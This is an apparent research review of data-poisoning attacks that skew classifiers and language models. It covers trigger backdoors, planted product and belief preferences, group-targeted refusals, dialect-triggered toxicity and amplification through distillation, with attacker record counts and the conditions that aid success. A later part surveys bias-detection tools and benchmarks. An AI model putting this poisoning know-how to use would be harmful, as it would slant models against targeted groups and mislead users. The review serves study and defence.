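This is probably because the two studies used different kinds of false record. In a decision tree, a record chosen to tilt a straight boundary affects little more than the box it falls in. A copy with exactly the same features as one applicant can decide how the tree classifies that applicant's box, but it barely tilts a straight boundary. A developer who switched from logistic regression to a random forest might therefore only replace one weakness with another.

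#### Two later attacks and attempts to repeat them

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) proposed two more families of attack. An anchoring attack plants records that resemble real members of a group but carry the opposite label, which shifts the classifier's decision boundary around those people. An influence attack maximises a weighted sum of the model's error and the statistical link between group membership and the model's score. By changing the weight, the attacker can trade damage to accuracy against damage to fairness. The attack is named after influence functions, which estimate how much each record affects a trained model.

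Mehrabi and colleagues tested the influence attack and the anchoring attack on three datasets, covering credit, repeat offending and drug use, with gender as the protected attribute. The influence attack widened the gender gaps in selection rates and true positive rates the most. Anchoring was subtler and generally reduced accuracy less. Both usually outperformed an attack built on Solans and colleagues' objective, but Mehrabi and colleagues combined that objective with a different search method, so they weren't comparing against the attack as published.

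Mehrabi and colleagues added between 10% and 100% as many poisoned records as there were honest ones, so the poisoned records made up about 9% to 50% of the training data. Both of their attacks only add records.

Tafuro, Lombardo and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce the paper's results in *[Re] Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*. They report that they couldn't do so from the paper alone, and had difficulty even with its code. After rewriting part of the code and making numerous assumptions, they obtained similar findings that supported three of the paper's five main claims. They also found that changing the rule for stopping the attack changed how well it worked.

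Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2022), whose study has the same title, were more positive. They confirmed most of the claims, including that both attacks affect fairness, and published corrections for the rest. A third report, by Kirca, Hamerslag and colleagues (2022), has a title beginning with "[¬Re]", where "¬" is the logical sign for "not". On balance, the basic effect looks real, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact sizes, which depend on details the original paper left out.

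A newer attack works on a wider range of models. *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) found that anchoring attacks hardly widened the gap in selection rates for decision trees, and often narrowed it. The paper's new attack widened the gap by 58 to 78 percentage points on the same three datasets. The paper also proves that an attacker with an unlimited supply of planted records can force a naive Bayes model to base its decisions on group membership alone.

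Chan and Tong's abstract describes the planted share as a small fraction, but their main results table is for models trained on as many planted records as genuine ones. At that level, accuracy fell by more than 18 percentage points in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Any developer who tested such a model on clean data would see that something was wrong, so their largest gaps are not examples of subtle skewing. Chan and Tong also tested smaller amounts and generally found a stronger effect than earlier attacks had.

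### Which groups are easiest to skew

In "subpopulation poisoning", the attacker targets a narrower group than everyone of one sex or race. As *Fragile Giants* (2024) explains, the attacker chooses a kind of case rather than a fixed list of cases, so the harm extends to people who apply after training.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of attack and showed that it can work with few added examples. Adding 126 examples to a standard image dataset produced a 74% error rate on one cluster of similar images, while accuracy elsewhere stayed close to the clean model's. In a dataset of faces, 29 examples raised the error on one group by 50%. The attacker did not need to see the training data or alter anyone's photograph later.

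They also prove that, under certain assumptions, this weakness is unavoidable in models that decide locally, such as nearest-neighbour models, which copy the labels of the most similar records. A minority whose circumstances differ from the majority's may be better served by a model that can learn a separate pattern for it, but the same flexibility allows the model to learn a false pattern from planted records.

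Some groups are far more vulnerable to planted records than others. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) measured this on thousands of groups using linear support vector machines, which draw a straight boundary. For each group, they looked for the smallest number of planted records, as a percentage of the honest records, that made the model misclassify at least half the group.

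The most important factor in the artificial data was how cleanly the two classes separated. Where they overlapped heavily, nearly every group was easy to skew, and in one illustrated dataset even the hardest group needed only 3.5%. In a well-separated dataset, the illustrated groups needed from just over 5% to just under 36%. Lending is probably closer to the overlapping case, since many people who repay look much like people who default.

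Within a well-separated dataset, Rose and colleagues found that a group's size alone predicted very little about how easy it was to skew. The model's original accuracy on the group didn't predict much either. A better predictor was how much the model's penalty on honest data had to rise before it got the group wrong. Groups that required only a small rise were easy to skew. The same pattern held for 2,736 groups in US census data, which they defined by combinations of up to three characteristics, such as education and type of work.

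The loan example shows why the size of the targeted group can be a misleading guide to how many false records an intruder needs. A flexible model can refuse group B in one district without changing any other decision, which adds only 240 errors on the honest data. A simpler model might have one adjustment for group B and another for the district, but none for the combination. To refuse the same 400 people, it would have to become stricter with group B everywhere or with everyone in the district. The honest records of the other applicants affected would counteract that change, so the intruder would need many more false records.

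Rose and colleagues looked for a simpler warning sign in the data. Among some selected groups, vulnerability was related to how many nearby records had the opposite label, but they found it hard to extend such descriptions to groups in general. A lender that wanted to know which groups of applicants were most exposed would therefore have to test them one by one. For each group, it could train a second model to misclassify that group and check how much worse that model fits the unaltered records. This works only if the lender already has records it can trust.

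## How much altered data does it take to slant a language model?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that about 250 planted documents could install a hidden behaviour in language models of very different sizes. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training data. They trained each configuration three times and also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models.

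The researchers trained the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a visible breakdown. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

The result from Souly and colleagues doesn't show that 250 documents can give a model a general slant. Their models wrote gibberish, which favoured nobody, and did so only when they saw the trigger. The researchers also trained models to switch from English to German and, in fine-tuning, to answer harmful requests, but both behaviours also needed a trigger. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. They also didn't show that the effect would survive the later training that turns a model into a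 chatbot. When they imitated that training on a small scale, it removed most or nearly all of the German-switching behaviour.

### Count against rate

Before this study, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text, typically about 20 tokens per parameter. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, that number stays the same whatever the size of the dataset.

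The study's 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. Although 100 documents were not enough to alter the smallest model, 250 were enough to alter the largest. If the proportion of altered data were what mattered, about 2,200 documents would not have been enough for the largest model, because it trained on nearly 22 times as much text.

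Fine-tuning gave much the same result. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the German switch worked more than 80% of the time once the data included between 50 and 90 planted records, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 records or 100,000. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to the success rate *S*:

*S* = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

Here *n* is the number of records in the dataset and *k* is the number planted. Increasing *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 makes its logarithm five-thirds as large, and three or four more planted records are enough to offset that. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

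The count rule probably holds here because no honest document contains the trigger phrase, so only the planted records provide evidence about what should follow it. In the terms used earlier for classifiers, every local vote comes from a planted record, and adding honest text about other things doesn't change the margin.

A slant is different because it has to compete with honest text about the same subject. Suppose someone plants 250 articles in favour of an airline that 50,000 other articles discuss. The planted articles make up 0.5% of the model's training articles about the airline. If the whole corpus grows tenfold, the honest coverage will probably grow with it, and the planter would need 2,500 articles to keep the same share, as under the rate rule. But if the subject is a town council candidate covered by only 20 honest articles, 250 planted ones make up 93% of the coverage. A bigger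 corpus may contain no more articles about the candidate, so 250 would still be enough to dominate, as under the count rule.

If this reasoning is right, the size of the whole dataset matters less than the amount of honest text on the subject. That would also explain why the Pravda network's page count and its share of a web crawl are poor predictors of its effect.

### Beliefs and product preferences in pre-training

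Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, measured a slant that needed no trigger. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which they had planted. The planted text favoured one side in 50 comparisons between competing products, such as HP and Epson printers, and gave the wrong answer to 50 factual comparisons. The researchers then trained the models as chatbots and asked them about the same comparisons in different wording.

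The poisoned models consistently leaned towards the planted answers about both products and facts. One 7-billion-parameter model generated the claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California. The later chatbot training did not remove this bias, although it did overwrite a planted trigger meant to make the models answer harmful requests.

These results show the direction of the slant better than its strength. Zhang and colleagues counted a comparison as a success if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the competing one. A model that moved from 49% to 51% would count the same as one that moved to 99%. An unpoisoned model may have no firm preference between two similar printers, so a small shift could be enough to produce a success.

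Zhang and colleagues' rate of 0.1% amounts to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Part of the difference comes from the number of targets. If Zhang and colleagues divided the tokens evenly among their 100 comparisons, each comparison received about a million, or 2.4 times as many as Souly and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues tried no smaller amount for beliefs, so 0.1% isn't an established minimum. The 0.001% figure in their abstract comes from an experiment in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish.

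Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically alter 0.1% of a model's training data. They cite an estimate that someone could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in time for the periodic copies that developers train on. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the dataset they drew on, so this would be about 0.27% of that dataset. An attacker who relied on Wikipedia alone would have to rewrite about 2.3% of it to reach 0.1%. That seems like a lot to rewrite unnoticed, though a campaign about one product would presumably need far less than one about a hundred.

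### Refusing one group

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so even a high poisoning rate may involve few records. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) taught models to refuse harmless requests about a chosen group. With 1% of the data altered, the medical chatbot ChatDoctor refused health questions from patients of one racial group often enough to create a 23-percentage-point gap between groups. If that dataset had 10,000 records, like the one in their main experiments, 1% would be 100 records.

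The main experiments targeted men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. With 200 of 10,000 records altered, Llama2-7B refused 68% of requests about these groups. With 1,200 altered, it refused about 90%, so six times as many altered records increased refusals by only a third. Even with 1,200 altered records, the tested models refused only about 2% of requests on unrelated topics. In another test, a slanted model's CV summaries created a 27-point gap in selection between graduates of a targeted university and others.

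These numbers may not apply to other kinds of slant. Chatbots have already learned to refuse dangerous requests, and Al Mamun and colleagues argue that extending a refusal to new topics is easier than teaching a new behaviour. The number of altered records is also a poor measure of exposure unless one knows how many times the model was trained on them. Al Mamun and colleagues made 100 passes over the data in their main experiments, so the model processed 200 altered records 20,000 times in total, while most of the fine-tuning runs by Souly and colleagues used a single pass.

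### A dialect as the trigger

A trigger can also be something ordinary people do. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) planted hostile, stereotyped answers triggered by requests in African American Vernacular English. Speakers of the dialect would set off these answers by writing as they normally do, without an attacker present. They would experience a general slant, though users who write in Standard American English may see little of it.

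The team fine-tuned two Llama 3.2 models on datasets of about 4,000 and 15,000 ordinary records, with between 4 and 200 planted records. They scored the answers with an automatic toxicity detector, apparently on a scale from 0 to 100. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the score for requests in the dialect rose from 0.6 to 23.8 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 5.3 to 35.1 in the 3-billion-parameter model. The scores for Standard English rose less, to 11.5 and 4.5 respectively.

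The results of this study are too erratic to show whether the effect depends on the number of planted records or their share of the dataset, even though the design was suited to testing this, with 200 planted records in datasets of two sizes.

| Model | Toxicity before poisoning | 200 records at 5% | 200 records at 1.31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.6 | 23.8 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | 35.1 | 2.4 |
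| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.0 | 2.5 | 24.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 14.5 | 20.0 |

The last two columns should be about equal under the count rule, and the 5% column should be clearly higher under the rate rule. But the 1.31% column is higher in three of the four models, and in Llama 3.2 3B toxicity at 1.31% fell below its level before poisoning. In that model, 50 planted records in the larger dataset produced a score of 16.6, while 100 produced 1.5. Abbas and colleagues give one figure for each setting, so chance differences between training runs could account for much of this. The basic finding that a few hundred records can make a model hostile to speakers of one dialect looks sound, but their claim that larger models are more susceptible does not, given the results at 1.31%.

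### How a student can exceed its teacher

A model can also pick up slant from another model's answers, even if its own developers never handled an altered record. Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter teacher model on 10,000 examples. They had planted 25 of these (0.25%) to make the model promote a fictitious company, Gibble, when it summarised product reviews. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter student model on the teacher's answers.

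The teacher promoted Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries and the student in 76.9%, averaged over three runs. The spreads were 9.8 and 7.2 points, so the difference between teacher and student could be chance. Neither promoted Gibble on other tasks, and both scored about as well as unpoisoned models on a general-knowledge test.

The student's training data nevertheless explains how it could match or exceed its teacher. The student learned from 5,000 of the teacher's answers, 500 for each of ten tasks. If the teacher promoted Gibble in 69.4% of its 500 review summaries, about 347 of the student's examples promoted it too. Distillation would have raised the share of biased examples from 0.25% (25 of 10,000) to about 7% (347 of 5,000).

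A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would promote Gibble only 69.4% of the time. But a small student may find it easier to learn "mention Gibble in review summaries" than to learn which summaries the teacher left Gibble out of. Models also often generate text with settings that favour likelier continuations, which strengthens an already strong tendency. Either effect could make the student promote Gibble more often than its teacher does.

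A second experiment gives clearer evidence of amplification. Chaudhari and colleagues planted 50 examples across several tasks to spread the promotion as widely as possible. On tasks that neither model had trained on, the teacher promoted Gibble 5.6% of the time and the student 33.4%, a difference far larger than the spread between runs. The teacher had also trained on 9,950 ordinary examples, which taught it that most answers don't mention Gibble. Roughly 3,460 of the student's 5,000 examples contained promotion, across the tasks it was learning, so its training gave it much less basis for treating the promotion as an exception.

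A developer who inspected the student's training data could at least see the word "Gibble" in it. In subliminal learning, by contrast, a student picks up a teacher's trait from data with no visible sign of the trait.

### What makes a preference easier to plant

The result depends on more than the number of altered records. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention a chosen target (a year, animal, place or person) in poems and stories. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 planted ones. On average, the models mentioned the target in 38.8% of poems. Under the most favourable conditions, 11 of the 12 did so more than 70% of the time. On unrelated tasks, the average was about 0.5%. This measures how easily a model acquires a habit, which is only part of a slant, because a model can mention Guatemala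 in a poem without favouring it.

Several conditions made a large difference:

- When the planted examples mentioned a fixed target five times instead of once, success rose from 26.0% to 57.7%, although the number of records stayed at ten.
- Long answers were harder to influence. Success fell from 33.7% for texts of about 100 words to 11.4% for texts of about 1,000.
- Tasks that left the model more freedom were easier to influence. The average was 38.8% for poems written from a title, 22.0% for stories expanded from a short summary, and 12.3% for stories that had to include given facts.
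- Models learned some categories as general rules. After seeing seven different years in the planted examples, they used an average of 39 in their own poems. With people's names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen, and succeeded only 12.7% of the time.

Model size had no significant effect. Zhang and colleagues likewise found no pattern in their belief results that size clearly explained.

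The fine-tuning method seemed to matter most. Success averaged 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and only 4.7% when the researchers retrained every parameter. Sun and colleagues think LoRA concentrates the planted signal. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher with LoRA, so each example changed the trained parameters more. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate sixteenfold for GPT-3.5-turbo, the number of planted records needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Part of the gap between LoRA and full retraining may therefore come from the learning rate, and this evidence is too weak to justify treating full retraining as a defence.

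### Which rule fits slant without a trigger

The table lists the main results. The effects are measured on different scales, and the ChatDoctor count is the estimate given above.

| Study | Training stage | Model size | Altered data | Poisoning rate | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pre-training | 600M–13B | 250 documents | 0.00016–0.0035% of tokens | Phrase | Gibberish at every size |
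| Zhang and colleagues | Pre-training | 604M–7B | 100 million tokens | 0.1% of tokens | None | Consistent lean towards planted beliefs and products |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | Fine-tuning | ChatDoctor | About 100 records | 1% | None | 23-point gap between racial groups |
| Al Mamun and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 7B | 200 records | 2% | None | 68% of targeted requests refused |
| Abbas and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 1B | 200 records | 5% | Dialect | Toxicity up from 0.6 to 23.8 |
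| Chaudhari and colleagues | Fine-tuning (teacher) | 9B | 25 records | 0.25% | None | Promotion in 69.4% of review summaries |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | Distillation (student) | 2B | Teacher's answers only | No records planted directly | None | Promotion in 76.9% of review summaries |
| Sun and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 2B–32B | 10 records | 1% | None | Target mentioned in 38.8% of poems |

None of the experiments without a trigger shows whether the slant depends on the number of altered records or on their share of the data. Zhang and colleagues tested only one amount of planted text in a dataset of one size. The fine-tuning studies varied the number of altered records but kept the rest of the data about the same size, so the number and the share rose together.

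The designs of two of the studies fit the idea that slant depends on what share of the text on the same subject is altered. Chaudhari and colleagues kept the teacher's ordinary tasks separate from the student's. Review summarising was one of the student's tasks, so the 25 planted examples were the only examples of it in the teacher's fine-tuning data. PoisonForge likewise included no honest poems from the same task as its ten planted ones. Planted examples made up 0.25% and 1% of the data overall, but 100% of the data for the targeted task. A company's model would probably be much harder to slant with 25 planted review summaries if its dataset already held 500 honest ones.

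Souly and colleagues provide some indirect support from their attempts to remove a planted behaviour. A small amount of text that contradicted the behaviour did more to counter it than a large amount of unrelated text. Mixing tens of thousands of ordinary records with the planted ones did little to stop GPT-3.5-turbo from learning to switch to German. But when they trained the poisoned model further on 100 examples of German questions answered in English, the trigger worked less than 30% of the time. The timing of those examples may have helped as well as their content, because they came after the poisoning.

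For slant without a trigger, the evidence favours neither a fixed number of altered records nor a fixed share of the dataset. The best guess is that the amount needed depends on how much unaltered material covers the same subject or task. It would stay roughly constant for an obscure subject and grow with the dataset for a well-covered one. A direct test would keep the planted records the same and vary only the number of unaltered records about their subject. Fine-tuning runs of the size in PoisonForge take about half an hour on one processor, so the test would need little computing time at that stage, but much more in pre-training.

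## What do bias-detection tools measure, and at what point in training?

Most bias-detection tools compare how often people in each group receive a favourable label or decision. Before training, they can compare only the labels in the training records. During training, they can also compare each checkpoint's predictions, and once the finished model is in use, they can compare its decisions about real people.

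Four well-known tools cover parts of this process. IBM developed AI Fairness 360. Fairlearn began at Microsoft in 2018 and became an independent community project in 2021. Amazon SageMaker Clarify is part of Amazon's paid service for building models. Google's TensorFlow Data Validation checks any dataset for errors and unexpected changes, and is not specifically a fairness tool.

To illustrate these measures with numbers, suppose that a lender tests its model on 300 past borrowers whose records it kept out of training, and that its training data has the same proportions.

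| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 200 | 100 |
| Repaid | 120 | 50 |
| Model would approve | 120 | 45 |
| Of those, repaid | 108 | 40 |
| Of those, defaulted | 12 | 5 |

### Before training: group sizes and label rates

The simplest check compares the sizes of the groups. Clarify's class imbalance metric is the difference in size divided by the total, which is (200 − 100) / 300 = 0.33 here. Equal groups would give 0. In *Amazon SageMaker Clarify*, Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021) suggest using it to find groups with too few records, for example because of biased sampling.

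The difference in label rates compares the outcomes in the records:

*q*(A) − *q*(B) = 120/200 − 50/100 = 0.10

Here *q* is the share of a group's records with the favourable label, "repaid". The calculation needs labels and group membership but no model, and it treats every label as true. According to *Difference in Proportions of Labels (DPL)*, in the Amazon Web Services documentation, whether a large gap is a problem depends on the case.

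Sometimes another factor explains the gap. Hardt and colleagues use the well-known example of admissions to Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate overall because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. (They say that women did better in every department, which overstates it, but women did do better in several of the largest.) To control for a factor like this, Clarify first splits the data into subsets, such as departments. In each subset *i* it takes the disadvantaged group's share of the refusals minus its share of the acceptances, *DD*ᵢ. It then averages the results, weighting each subset by its number of records *n*ᵢ:

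conditional demographic disparity = (1/*n*) Σ *n*ᵢ *DD*ᵢ

A long list of metrics may include several that measure the same thing. AWS's *Pre-training Bias Metrics* lists eight, but when the label is a simple yes or no, two of them, total variation distance and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure, equal the size of the difference in label rates. For this lender, all three figures would be 0.10.

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) also calculates the gap in label rates, both as a difference and as a ratio. The toolkit keeps a simple history of each dataset. Whenever one of its algorithms modifies the data, the new version keeps a link to the old one and the details of the change. This could help an investigator, but only with changes made through the toolkit, because the history would not show edits made to the file before it was loaded.

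### Comparing one batch with the last

Lenders and spam filters keep receiving new records, so developers also need to know whether a new batch differs from earlier ones. In TensorFlow Data Validation, a developer first sets up a schema, which describes the columns the data should have and the values each may contain. The tool can draft a schema from existing data, although TensorFlow strongly advises developers to review the draft. The tool then flags anything that breaks the schema, such as an unknown payment type. It would not flag a false "defaulted" label, because "defaulted" is a permitted value.

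A separate check looks for drift, meaning a change in how common each value is. For a column of categories, the tool reports the largest change in any one value's share:

*d* = max |*p*(*v*) − *r*(*v*)| over all values *v*

Here *p*(*v*) is the share of records with value *v* in the new batch and *r*(*v*) is its share in the previous one. If 60% of last month's records carried the label "repaid" and 57% of this month's do, *d* is 0.03. The tool raises a warning if *d* exceeds a threshold the developer has chosen. For columns of numbers, such as income, it measures distance with Jensen–Shannon divergence instead.

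Choosing the threshold is hard because ordinary changes in who applies will set off a low one every month, while a high one will miss a large change in a small group. TensorFlow Data Validation can also compute its statistics for slices, such as each state within each country, which makes such a change easier to see.

### During training: the same measures at each checkpoint

The fairness literature uses "in-training" mainly for methods that change how a model learns, such as fairness constraints. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) uses the term this way. Measuring a model while it trains is a different task, which developers usually have to set up themselves.

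Fairlearn's main measuring tool, MetricFrame, takes true labels, predictions and the groups people belong to, and calculates any chosen measure for each group. The predictions can come from an unfinished model, so a developer can run every checkpoint on the same held-out examples and log the results for each group alongside overall accuracy. Fairlearn can also plot performance against fairness for several models, and a developer could plot checkpoints in the same way.

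Small slices make these logs noisy. Only 50 people in group B repaid, so if three of them switch from approval to refusal between two checkpoints, the group's true positive rate falls by six percentage points. Decisions on borderline cases often change during training, so a steady fall over many checkpoints is better evidence of a real shift than a single drop.

### After training: decisions and errors

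The table shows the main measures for the lender's 300 borrowers. In it, *s* is the selection rate, TPR is the true positive rate, and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of defaulters the model would have approved.

| Measure | Formula | Result | What it needs besides group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in label rates | *q*(A) − *q*(B) | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | Labels |
| Demographic parity difference | *s*(A) − *s*(B) | 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15 | Decisions |
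| Disparate impact ratio | *s*(B) / *s*(A) | 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75 | Decisions |
| Equal opportunity difference | TPR(A) − TPR(B) | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | Decisions and true labels |
| Equalised odds | Equal TPR and equal FPR | Gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 | Decisions and true labels |

The measures that need only decisions are easier to use on a live system, because the lender knows immediately whom it approved. True labels arrive later, if at all, because the lender has to wait to see whether a borrower repays and never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. It can calculate a true positive rate for past borrowers, as here, but they may differ from the people who apply now.

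A ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Solans and colleagues trace the rule to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. It is a rule of thumb from employment, and passing it does not show that a lender obeys the law. Weerts and colleagues deliberately keep legal terms out of Fairlearn's documentation for similar reasons. Rounding can also matter near the threshold. AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* gives an example in which selection rates of 50% and 60% produce a ratio of 0.8, but the unrounded ratio is about 0.83, which is further above the threshold.

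AWS recommends comparing the first two rows to see how training changed the gap. Here, the gap grew from 10 points in the labels to 15 in the model's decisions. This could be because the model is too simple or had too few records from group B to learn from.

The tools summarise equalised odds in different ways. By default, Fairlearn reports the larger of the two gaps, which is 0.10. AI Fairness 360's "average odds difference" takes their mean, which is 0.075 here in absolute terms, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. If a model wrongly refused more of group B's good borrowers and wrongly approved more of its bad ones, the average could be zero even though the model was worse for group B on both counts, so it is safer to look at the two gaps separately.

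### Why the measures disagree

Suppose the lender had a perfect model that approved everyone who would repay and nobody else. Its equal opportunity difference would be zero, and it would satisfy equalised odds. But it would approve 60% of group A and 50% of group B, so its demographic parity difference would be 0.10. As long as repayment rates differ, the lender can close that gap only by approving some people who will default or refusing some who will repay.

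The lender's actual model treats the two groups almost equally by one measure and unequally by another. Of the people it would approve, 90% in group A and 89% in group B repaid, so an approval means nearly the same thing in both groups. But it would refuse 20% of group B's good borrowers and only 10% of group A's.

A well-known American dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had the same form. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that the scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Bellamy and colleagues see the dispute as fundamentally about which measure was right, and cite a proof that no model can in general satisfy every definition of fairness at once.

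An example in AWS's documentation shows how a single measure can mislead. A model approves 60 of 100 middle-aged applicants and 30 of 50 others. The selection rates are equal, so the demographic parity difference is zero. But the records show 70 approvals for the middle-aged group and 20 for the others, so the model has shifted ten approvals from the middle-aged group to the others. A developer would need to know whether the records or the model was right, and could not tell from these figures alone.

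Bellamy and colleagues included more than 71 bias metrics in the first release of AI Fairness 360 because no single metric suits every situation. But a developer who is deliberately skewing a model can publish only the metrics that look good. An outside checker should therefore choose the metrics before seeing any results.

### After launch

Clarify, as Hardt and colleagues describe it, can repeat its measurements on live data at regular intervals, such as every hour. Before launch, the user sets an acceptable range for a measure. Each time Clarify recalculates the measure, it also calculates a 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the new data and seeing how much the result varies. It sends an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the acceptable range, which prevents false alarms when few decisions have come in. But this also means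 that more decisions about a small group have to accumulate before a real change triggers an alert.

TensorFlow Data Validation can compare live data with the training data using the same distance measure as before. In its documentation's example, the share of customers who pay in cash differs by 0.044, above the threshold of 0.01. According to TensorFlow, two common causes of such a mismatch are that developers lacked enough of the right data and trained on other data instead, or that a faulty sampling method picked up only part of the live data.

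### Which tools are still maintained

Of the four tools, only Fairlearn has clearly had a new release in 2026. The *fairlearn* page on piwheels, an index of Python software, dates version 0.14.0 to 7 June 2026. AI Fairness 360 looks dormant. The newest version on piwheels' *aif360* page is from April 2024, and Cloudsmith's *aif360* page still listed it as the latest in March 2026, with 200 open issues. As of March 2026, the latest release on piwheels' *tensorflow-data-validation* page was from June 2025.

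Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, and AWS says in *Clarify availability change* that it will keep working on security and availability but will not add features. Clarify relies on Model Monitor after a model is launched, and Amazon has closed that service to new customers too, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*.

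| Tool | Before training | During training | After training | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | Compares label rates | Can measure a checkpoint's predictions | Compares decisions and errors | No release since April 2024, as of March |
| Fairlearn | Can remove correlations between inputs and group membership | Can measure a checkpoint's predictions | Compares any chosen measure by slice | New release in June |
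| Clarify | Compares group sizes and label rates | Not its main use | Compares decisions and errors, then monitors them | Closed to new customers |
| TensorFlow Data Validation | Checks schema and drift between batches | Does not examine the model | Compares live data with training data | Last release June 2025, as of March |

A lender that can no longer use Clarify mostly loses the tool's scheduling, alerts and record-keeping, which it would have to rebuild. AWS tells departing users that the bias metrics are standard arithmetic, which they can reproduce with ordinary data-analysis software. A lender could work out the main results by hand using the table at the start of this section.

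### Counting answers from a language model

Chatbots don't usually give yes-or-no decisions about people, so testers need questions whose answers they can count. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a large set of them in *BBQ* (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering). Each question offers three answers. A question in the same style might describe two clerks, aged 24 and 67, who both signed up for a software course, and then ask which of them was afraid of computers. The right answer is "unknown", because the description gives no evidence either way. A model that picks the older clerk is relying on a stereotype.

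To score the ambiguous questions, let *b* be the number of answers that match the stereotype and *c* the number that name the other person:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2*b*/(*b* + *c*) − 1)

If a model answers 100 such questions with 80 "unknown", 15 stereotyped answers and 5 that go against the stereotype, its accuracy is 0.8 and its bias score is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A model that guessed often but equally in both directions would have a bias score of zero, so the score has to be reported with the accuracy.

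A model could also get a perfect score on these questions by always answering "unknown". BBQ therefore includes a second version of each question with enough information to answer it. The description might add that the younger clerk had always avoided computers and the older one had written programs for years. If the model still picks the older clerk, its answer reflects the stereotype rather than the evidence.

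In a paired-prompt test, the tester writes two requests that are identical except for the group they name, then compares the responses, so the test needs no right answer. Clarify's "flip test" is similar but applies to classifiers. It finds people in different groups who are otherwise alike and checks whether they get different decisions. AWS also points users to fmeval, a library for testing language models that includes a test for stereotypes.

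Pairing makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose a tester submits 400 CVs twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The model recommends an interview for both versions of 300 CVs and for neither version of 60. It recommends only the A version of 30 and only the B version of 10. The selection rates are 82.5% and 77.5%, a ratio of 0.94, well above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. But if the name made no difference, a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only about twice in a thousand tests. The tester can be fairly confident that the name matters, though the effect is modest.

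### Political slant

Two developers published tests of political slant in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to strongly liberal or conservative. A language model graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors.

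OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. Most people use ChatGPT for things that have nothing to do with politics, so the figure would be more useful as a share of answers to political questions.

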